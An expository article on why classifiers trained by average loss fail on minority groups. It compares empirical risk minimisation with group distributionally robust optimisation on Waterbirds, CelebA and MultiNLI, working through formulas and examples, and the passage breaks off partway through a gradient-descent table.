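# Is Out-of-Distribution Failure a Problem of the Model or of Its Training? Average Loss and Minority Groups

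## Average loss, groups and the competing explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "waterbird" to a photograph. Engineers usually build one by training a model, now most often a neural network, on examples with known labels. An algorithm adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model makes few mistakes on those examples. Engineers then measure its accuracy on new examples from the same source. This measurement can overstate how well the model will work in use, where inputs often follow a different distribution from the training examples. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and accuracy on them is often much lower.

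In some out-of-distribution failures, the model already does badly on a small class of cases when training ends. Nobody notices because those cases are rare, but later they become common. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the model or its training, partly because they use the words "model" and "training" loosely.

### What training minimises

A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default way to train, means choosing the parameters θ with the lowest average penalty over the n training examples:

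$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is an input and y is its label. The average on the right is the objective. The optimiser, which the formula does not specify, is the rule that updates the parameters step by step to search for the minimum.

To see whom an average hides, one has to split the data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They take an attribute *a* of the input that correlates with the label in the training data, and form one group for each pair (y, a). With two kinds of bird and two kinds of background there are four groups. Worst-group accuracy is then the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

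$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \min_{g} \; \Pr\big(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every group, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature predicts the label in the majority groups but misleads in the minority groups, such as the water behind the bird. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a medical example, in which models infer a disease from the medical devices visible in a scan.

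A spurious correlation does exist in the data, and a model can benefit from using it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression models, a trade-off between dependence on the spurious feature and test loss, so some dependence can lower the error on data from the training distribution. An ordinary test set therefore won't expose the problem, and a model that has it may even score better.

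### Three datasets

Most experiments on this question use the same few datasets. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the first of the three below and divided the other two into groups. The last column gives their ERM results for pretrained networks (ResNet50 for images, BERT for text) that they trained further until the loss stopped falling.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM accuracy, average / worst group |
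|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) | 82.5% / 65.7% |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests, as the appendix to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* explains. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that ignores the bird and goes by the background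 alone, with water meaning waterbird and land meaning landbird, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every image in the two small groups.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. The misleading correlation is that blond people in the set are nearly always women (22,880 women against 1,387 men). People without blond hair, however, divide almost evenly, into 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Definitions in the literature tend to overlook this asymmetry. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), for example, describes a setting in which every class has a majority group that follows the correlation and a minority group that breaks it. If "blond" goes with "female" and "not blond" with "male", that description doesn't fit the larger class, where the women should be the minority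 but slightly outnumber the men. A classifier that used gender alone would be right on only 55% of the training portraits. Presumably classifiers also use the hair's appearance and rely on gender in doubtful cases, which makes them less accurate on blond men.

Each example in MultiNLI, a text dataset, pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses used *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* disproportionately in contradictions, so a negation word suggests "contradiction". This is misleading for a pair such as "The shop was empty" and "Nobody was in the shop", which is an entailment and belongs to the smallest group. MultiNLI may be a poorer example of a spurious correlation than its popularity suggests. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorted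 twelve datasets by the kinds of imbalance they contain. It listed spurious correlation for both Waterbirds and CelebA, but only "attribute imbalance" for MultiNLI, meaning that one value of the attribute is much rarer than another.

The small groups also make the measurements noisy. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so each one changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point. At accuracies near 45%, the standard error is close to four points. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, because its makers balanced the backgrounds within each class of the test set.

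That balancing also affects the average accuracy. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues undo it by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set before averaging. Without this weighting, the same classifier has a noticeably lower average.

### When a small group grows

The point about weights also explains how a failure on 56 images turns into an out-of-distribution failure. Suppose the training data are a mixture of groups with shares α, the data met in use are a mixture of the same groups with shares β, and each group keeps its own distribution P:

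$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

A fixed classifier has some error rate on each group, and its overall error in use is the sum of those rates weighted by β. In slides on their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues gave the four rates for one Waterbirds classifier: 0.4% on landbirds on land, 5% on waterbirds on water, 21% on landbirds on water and 40% on waterbirds on land. The overall error is 2.7% with the training shares and 13.3% with the shares of the balanced test set. If the correlation reversed, so that 95% of each kind of bird appeared against the "wrong" background, it would be about 24%. The classifier's parameters are the same in all three cases. Its error with the training shares is low because few of the training birds appeared against the "wrong" background, where it does badly.

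The same sum shows why researchers track worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest overall accuracy that any mix of the known groups can produce. The worst group's error here is 40%, so the overall error cannot exceed 40% whatever the shares β are, and it reaches 40% when every example comes from that group.

It guarantees nothing about groups that nobody has measured. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes two kinds of shift by their mixture weights. In a subpopulation shift, every group met in use also occurred in training, and only the proportions differ. In a domain shift, which the paper calls "domain generalization", the new groups had zero weight in training. One of the datasets has tissue slides from several hospitals for training and from another hospital for testing. No re-weighting of the training hospitals produces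 the new one, so the calculation above does not apply.

Domain shift and subpopulation shift are not always easy to separate in practice. A hospital that contributed only a few slides was technically part of the training data, but a model could hardly have learned much from it. Some datasets also combine both shifts. For satellite images, Koh and colleagues train on earlier years, test on later ones, and compare regions of the world, with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Papers also differ in their terms. *BREEDS* (2020), another benchmark, uses "subpopulation shift" for groups that the model has not seen in training, which is a domain shift in the terms used here. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are all subpopulation shifts in the narrow sense, so results on them may not apply to new hospitals.

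### What could be at fault

When a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data and the trained model fails where that correlation breaks, the question becomes which component of the procedure, changed on its own, would have raised worst-group accuracy.

"The model" can mean at least three things: size (the number of parameters), architecture (how the network connects its parts), or learned features (the internal description of an input from which the network's last layer computes a label). Someone who says that a network "learned the background" may mean that it has no usable description of the bird, or only that its last layer gives the background too much weight. These two problems need different repairs. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) builds on an earlier observation that a network trained by ERM can still encode the core features while its final classifier depends heavily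 on the spurious ones. When that is the case, the features do not need to be replaced.

"Optimisation" is even more ambiguous, because blaming it can mean either of two claims. The first is that the average loss is the wrong objective to minimise. Li and colleagues argue that an average gives the majority groups a greater influence on the result. Reweighting, which multiplies the loss of examples from small groups, is a remedy for this. The second claim is that many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the optimiser's update rule (SGD, AdamW and Muon are examples) leads to one that depends on the spurious feature. An engineer can change the optimiser and keep the average loss, or change the loss and keep the optimiser, and success with either change is no evidence for the other claim.

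Some diagnoses don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study linear classifiers fitted on top of a network's features. They trace the failure to a preference for "simple" features, meaning directions in which the data vary a lot. The preference comes from keeping the classifier's weights small, which gradient descent does implicitly and a penalty on the weights does explicitly. Rescaling the features so that the data vary equally in all directions removes this preference. It is probably fair to describe the failure either as a fault of the features, because of their scale, or as a fault of the optimiser, because of its response to scale.

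No component may be to blame if the training data lack the necessary information. The clearest case is what Yang, Zhang and colleagues call attribute generalisation, in which some values of an attribute have no training examples. In a milder case, a group has too few examples, or labels too unreliable, to determine which pattern is right. A partial check is to see whether another procedure reaches high worst-group accuracy from the same data. If it does, the information was available, though some of it may have come from group labels or from pretraining on millions of other images.

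The obvious test is to change one component, hold the others fixed, and see whether worst-group accuracy changes. Holding the others fixed is difficult. In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but the same objective gave 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, and 63.7% after a search over training settings. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% for their own ERM baseline in 2026. If a new method beats a published ERM figure by ten points, the gain may come from the method or from better tuning. Comparisons within one paper, under the same conditions, are much more informative.

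Changing only one component of training can mislead, because the components interact. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) varied both the objective (ERM or group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group) and the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Under the usual weak penalty, where the networks fitted practically every training example, switching to group DRO did not help. Strengthening the penalty under ERM lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Making both changes raised it to 84.6%. Testing each change only on its own would have suggested that the objective doesn't matter and that strong penalties are harmful.

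The opposite mistake is to conclude from one successful repair that the condition it removed was *the* cause, since other repairs may work on the same failure. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which large models trained with reweighting did badly on the minority groups and smaller models did better. Large size also stopped doing harm when the researchers made the groups equally large or replaced the spurious feature with noise. The failure needed all of these conditions together, so removing any one of them relieved it.

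## How average loss and worst-group loss treat a minority

Suppose that 95% of the examples in a dataset belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, which is about the split between the two large and two small groups of Waterbirds. Suppose also that training can end with one of two rules. Rule S relies on the spurious feature and errs on 2% of the majority but on 90% of the minority. Rule C relies on the core feature, which is harder to recognise, and errs on 8% of each group. Their average errors are:

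$$\text{S: } 0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.064 \qquad \text{C: } 0.95 \times 0.08 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.080$$

ERM therefore leads to S, which has an average error of 6.4%, compared with 8% for C. An engineer who minimises the error of the worst group gets C, because its worst-group error is 8%, compared with 90% for S.

Out of every 100 examples, replacing S with C adds 5.7 mistakes among the 95 majority examples and removes 4.1 among the 5 minority examples. An average treats all mistakes alike, so the replacement looks like a loss. It starts to look like a gain when the minority's share α is large enough that S has the higher average error:

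$$0.02\,(1-\alpha) + 0.90\,\alpha > 0.08 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \frac{0.06}{0.88} \approx 0.068$$

Once the minority makes up more than about 6.8% of the training data, ERM also leads to C with the same model and optimiser.

If the minority stays at 5% of cases in use, S makes fewer mistakes than C. If the minority's share rises to 50%, S errs on 46% of cases and C on 8%. Preferring C therefore depends on expecting the shares to change, or on judging that no group should face a 90% error rate, whatever its size.

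A richer model can also represent a rule that errs on only 1% of each group. This rule has the lowest average error and the lowest worst-group error, so the two objectives agree. They also agree whenever one rule has a lower error than all the others in every group, because that rule then has the lowest average error under any weighting of the groups. The objectives can disagree only when reducing the error in one group means accepting a higher error in another.

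Changing the objective alone cuts the minority's error from 90% to 8% in the choice between S and C, so people who blame the objective are right about that choice. A better model can remove the need to choose, as people who blame the model argue, but only if its extra capacity also helps the minority. If the richer model's new rule erred on 1% of the majority and 60% of the minority, its average error would be just under 4%. ERM would lead to that rule, but the worst-group objective would still lead to C.

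### From all mixtures to the worst group

ERM takes the group shares in the training data as given. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions that the model might encounter. This set often contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* warns that this can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to distributions that will never occur. Group DRO uses prior knowledge to narrow the set to mixtures of known groups.

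Let L_g(θ) be the average loss in group g, and let q be a list of group shares, none negative and all adding up to one. Group DRO minimises the loss under the worst such list:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Like the overall error in use, this weighted average is highest when all the weight sits on the worst group. The maximum over infinitely many mixtures is therefore a maximum over a handful of groups:

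$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

In the example, the error of S is 0.02 + 0.88q, where q is the minority's share, and it rises to 90% when q is 1. The error of C is 8% at every q. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a numerical example, where the worst-case risk of ERM varied with the mix of sources in the training data, while that of group DRO stayed stable.

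*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example of why one might distrust each group's share of the training data. Each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests, so its share reflects how often doctors ordered that combination, which can change as clinical practice does.

Narrowing the set to mixtures of groups seems to matter in practice. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which standard DRO sometimes did worse than ERM, with worst-group accuracy close to zero. Group DRO substantially improved accuracy on the minority in one task.

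### The group DRO algorithm

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset before each update would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
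3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the parameters by a gradient step that is proportional to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ).

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. In practice, the researchers process a batch of examples at each step, which can update several groups together.

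Take two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and a step size of 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, 0.1 means that the model gives the right label a probability of about 90%, and 1.1 means about 33%. Updating both groups gives:

$$0.5\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.553, \qquad 0.5\,e^{1.1} \approx 1.502$$

Dividing by the sum, 2.055, gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The next gradient step lowers 0.27 times the first group's loss plus 0.73 times the second's.

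If the losses did not change, the second group's weight would rise to 0.88 after another update and 0.95 after a third. But the gradient steps now give more weight to the second group's loss, so that loss should fall. Once the two losses are equal, the update multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the division returns them to their previous values. The step size controls how quickly the weights change. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 1, the first update would have moved the weights only to about 0.498 and 0.502.

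An earlier algorithm for group DRO used only the group with the highest average loss to update the model at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they adjusted the group weights gradually instead. Their version's running time differs from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data.

They also prove that after T steps, the average of the parameters visited has a worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where the search could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is empirical.

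### Experiments with strong regularisation

The worst-group objective can only make a difference if lowering the loss in one group raises it in another. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

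One measure was a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the data for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, worst group (training / test) | Group DRO, worst group (training / test) | Average test accuracy (ERM / group DRO) |
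|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

ERM's accuracies on its own training data are probably the most informative figures. With the strong penalty, the network's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7%, which matches 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, even though it had trained on all of them. Its average training accuracy was 97.6%. This is an instance of rule S. The penalty left the network unable to fit every example, and the average loss was lowest when the errors fell on the smallest group.

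Group DRO used the same pretrained architecture, images and penalty, and reached 97.5% accuracy on its worst training group. A network of this kind could therefore represent a much better rule for the minority, and the training images and group labels were enough to find one. On these two image datasets and under these settings, the results strongly support attributing the failure to the training objective.

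Comparing ERM and group DRO at their best settings gives a fairer estimate of the objective's effect than the 63-point gap on Waterbirds. That gap was measured with the strong penalty, which hurt ERM badly and which nobody would choose if they wanted good worst-group accuracy from ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over settings for each objective separately, the best worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ERM to 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. These are gains of 28, 41 and 11 points.

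With the usual weak penalty, both objectives ended at 41.1% on CelebA and were less than a point apart on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM, so the paper's general claim that group DRO brings no improvement in this setting is too strong.

For BERT, the text network, early stopping was the only form of regularisation that improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Stronger penalties left it the same or lowered it.

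Group DRO usually lowered average accuracy by only a few percentage points. With early stopping the drop was between 0.6 and 2.8 points, and with the strong penalty the average on Waterbirds rose slightly. In the search over settings, the average fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds drop means that average error more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, so the more robust classifier would make more than twice as many mistakes on bird photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set.

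### Adjusting for small groups

A network with low training loss on a small group may still have high loss on new examples from it. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with group DRO and the strong penalty, its accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Even if the groups had equal training losses, the network would therefore do worse on the smallest group at test time.

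Their correction adds a term to each group's loss that shrinks as the group grows:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. For Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best on the validation data. The term is then 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 ≈ 0.03 for landbirds on land. With this term added, the two groups' losses are equal when the training loss is about 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. This difference allows for the loss on waterbirds on land to be higher on new images.

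Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group is far larger and the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting the constant C too high overcorrects. At C = 4, the small Waterbirds groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

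Adding the same term under ERM would not change which θ minimizes the loss, because the average of the terms over the groups does not depend on θ.

### When reweighting gives the same result

In the two-rule example, an easier way to get rule C is to multiply the loss of minority examples until they count for more than 6.8% of the total. This has the same effect as the worst-group objective, which raises the question of whether group DRO ever does more than choose good weights.

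Sagawa and colleagues included a simple form of reweighting in the search over settings. This method draws training examples from every group equally often. The accuracies below are percentages, with the worst group first and the average second.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
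| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieves more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO's remaining advantage is 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, both at most about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did 13 points worse than group DRO. It also did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. This doesn't rule out reweighting on MultiNLI, since weights other than equal shares might work.

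Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some weighting of the groups. But the right weights depend on that solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the group DRO problem.

For losses that are not convex, Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove something weaker. Suppose that θ* is a group DRO solution and that some small change to it would lower the loss of every group. The change would also lower the highest loss, so θ* could not have been a solution. No such change exists, and it follows that for some group weights λ the gradients cancel out:

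$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0$$

The solution is therefore a stationary point of a reweighted average loss, where the gradient is zero. This point could be a maximum rather than a minimum, in which case gradient descent on the reweighted loss would move away from it.

Słowik and Bottou construct such a case with one parameter w and two groups, whose losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w) plus a tiny term that keeps w from growing without limit. At w = 0 both losses are about 0.76, and any move raises one of them, so this is the group DRO solution. At w = 3 the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, with an equal-weight average of about 0.02. With unequal weights, either w = 3 or w = −3 gives an even lower weighted average. Minimising the weighted loss therefore always lowers one group's loss by raising the other's, and no choice of weights gives the solution at w = 0.

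The two methods can agree when the group losses curve upwards at the solution, because the stationary point is then a local minimum of the reweighted loss. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this is usually the case in large networks, where training tends to end in regions that are flat except for a few directions that curve upwards. They say that a definite claim would need more evidence.

Finite data complicate the choice of weights further. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, point out that the textbook choice, weighting each group by its share in use divided by its share in training, is only right for unlimited data. With few minority examples, heavy weights make the model depend on the accidents of those examples. For a linear regression in which two groups differ only by a constant, they derive the best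 effective share p* for the minority:

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{use}} + \eta\, p_{\text{train}}}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\, p_{\text{train}}(1 - p_{\text{train}})}$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features, n the number of training examples and Δ the difference between the groups. If σ² and Δ are both 1, there are 99 features, and the minority grows from 5% in training to 50% in use, the best share is about 42% for 10,000 examples and 37% for 5,000, compared with the textbook choice of 50% in both cases.

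This differs from the adjustment for small groups, which puts *more* emphasis on a group when it has few examples, because the two corrections have different aims. Holstege and colleagues minimise the expected loss for one known mixture, and the groups in their regression share every slope, so majority examples also help estimate the minority's slopes. The adjustment guards against a high loss in the worst group, whatever its share. An engineer with 56 examples of a group still has to decide which of these situations is closer to their own, because neither formula can determine that.

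### Choosing which losses to accept

The plain worst-group objective doesn't account for some groups being harder than others. Suppose the minority's photographs come from a bad camera, and no rule errs on fewer than 30% of them. One rule errs on 30% of each group, and another errs on 4% of the majority and 31% of the minority. The worst-group objective selects the first rule, which lowers the minority's error by one percentage point but raises the majority's by 26.

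Słowik and Bottou discuss a remedy, which is to subtract a calibration constant r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \right\}$$

If the constants are the lowest achievable errors, for example 4% for the majority and 30% for the minority, the rule with 30% error on both groups exceeds the majority's constant by 26 points. The other rule exceeds the minority's constant by only one point, so it is now the better choice. The adjustment for small groups has the same form, with −C/√n_g as the constant.

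Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of a reweighted average loss, including the plain average that ERM minimizes, is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem if the calibration constants equal the group losses at that minimum. In the two-rule example, constants of 2% and 90% make S the preferred rule, because C exceeds the majority's constant by 6 points and S exceeds neither. With suitable constants, a calibrated "worst-group" objective can therefore justify almost any treatment of the minority, so choosing the constants becomes the ethical or practical decision.

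In their illustration, a linear classifier trained by ERM is right on 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority, while the same kind of classifier trained with DRO is right on 83% and 82%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to lose 14 points of accuracy on the majority, and on whether a better model could avoid that drop.

They recommend first training a separate model on each group to see how well it can do. If the results are unacceptable, DRO is pointless, and the engineer should find out whether the data or the model is inadequate. If they are acceptable, the results can serve as calibration constants.

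The advice makes sense for groups such as speakers with different accents, but not for Waterbirds, where each group contains only one label. A classifier trained only on waterbirds on land can predict "waterbird" every time and make no mistakes on that group. The isolated error is therefore zero in every group, so it gives no information about difficulty, and the calibrated objective reduces to the plain one.

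### Group DRO in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still a standard baseline and close to the best results. In a 2026 comparison, Luo and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO, against 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM. Deep Feature Reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining, reaches 92.9% and 88.3% and needs group labels only for a small validation set.

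Such tables do not always compare methods under the same conditions, because papers often copy the group DRO figures. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, takes its group DRO numbers for Waterbirds and CelebA from the 2019 paper.

Research has shifted toward retraining models, especially their last layer. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines built on such retraining as the dominant design. One reason is that group labels for a whole training set are often unavailable.

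However, rough group labels may be good enough. In a supplementary CelebA experiment with the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% with ERM.

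Leaving a group out of the list altogether is riskier. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO with an incomplete list of groups can do worse than ERM on a group. This can happen because a group missing from the list has no weight in the maximum, while ERM still counts its examples in the average.

Jo and colleagues note that mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so methods that use high loss to find neglected examples select them too. Group DRO should have the same problem when the labelling errors are concentrated in one group, because that group's loss stays high however good the classifier is, and the algorithm keeps adding weight to the group.

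A lower group loss doesn't always mean better predictions. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests group DRO on structured prediction, where the output is a set of linked labels, here codes and sub-codes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. Changing how the weights are updated raised both scores by 1.13 points. At least for this task, the weighting scheme can evidently determine whether the worst-group objective improves or worsens predictions.

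Most of the good results also come from favourable conditions. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced like its test set, which makes it easy to choose a penalty or a value of C by worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues write in their appendix that they expect tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with little data and a strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets. They applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the spurious feature, which is not how engineers normally use it. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of these methods adds copies of training images, altered so that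 the spurious correlation no longer holds, so it changes the data and not only the objective.

Delzer and Bender also found that model selection became unreliable when the validation set contained very few minority examples. With ten examples, each image accounts for ten points of the group's measured accuracy, which is more than the improvement on Waterbirds from adjusting for small groups.

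## Why changing the loss can stop working when a model fits all its training data

Group DRO's gains over ERM were largest for networks that a strong penalty or early stopping kept from fitting all their training examples. For networks that do fit them all, there is a short argument that switching objectives is pointless.

If a model has zero loss on every training example, then its average loss, its loss under any positive weights w and its highest group loss are all zero, the lowest possible value:

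$$\ell_i(\theta) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \;=\; \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; 0$$

Every model that fits the training data perfectly is therefore optimal for ERM, reweighting and group DRO, however badly it does on new images of waterbirds on land. This is the main objection to blaming the objective. If ERM's solution already minimizes the worst-group training loss, it is hard to see how averaging the losses could be at fault.

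The usual classification losses never reach exactly zero, but large networks can bring them very close. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports these accuracies, in per cent, for networks that trained to convergence with default regularisation:

| Dataset | ERM, average (training / test) | ERM, worst group (training / test) | Group DRO, worst group (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
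| Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |

Here, unlike under the strong penalty, ERM fit the minority's training examples and made errors only on new ones. On CelebA, average accuracy was 5 points lower in testing than in training, and worst-group accuracy was 59 points lower. Group DRO responds to training losses, so it had almost nothing left to correct.

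On Waterbirds, group DRO still finished 17 points ahead. This is consistent with the argument, which shows only that neither objective ranks one perfect fit above another. Two training runs can still end at different perfect fits, depending on the path the optimiser takes. For simple models, that path can be worked out.

### Linear regression under any weights

Take a linear model that predicts θ·x, with more parameters than training examples, and suppose that no input is a weighted sum of the others. Gradient descent on the weighted squared loss makes this update:

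$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_i \,(\theta_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, use this formula to prove that the weights have no effect on the final model. The proof is short:

1. Each update adds multiples of the inputs x_i to θ. The weights change the multiples but never add a new direction, so if θ starts at zero, it always remains a combination of the inputs.
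2. Only one combination of the inputs fits every example. If two did, their difference v would also be a combination of the inputs, and v·x_i would be zero for every i. A vector that is both a combination of the inputs and perpendicular to all of them is perpendicular to itself, so v is zero.
3. If the weights are positive and the step size is small enough, the training error falls to zero. Gradient descent must therefore end at the single solution from step 2.

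This solution also has the smallest norm (the length of the vector θ) of all perfect fits. Any other perfect fit equals this solution plus a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, and adding a perpendicular vector makes θ longer.

For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. Every perfect fit has the form (1 − s, −1 − s, s) for some number s. Its squared norm is 2 + 3s², which is smallest at s = 0, so gradient descent from zero should end at (1, −1, 0). With a step size of 0.2, it passes through these points:

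| Updates | Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Unequal weights (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, −0.10, 0.00) | (0.18, −0.02, 0.16) |
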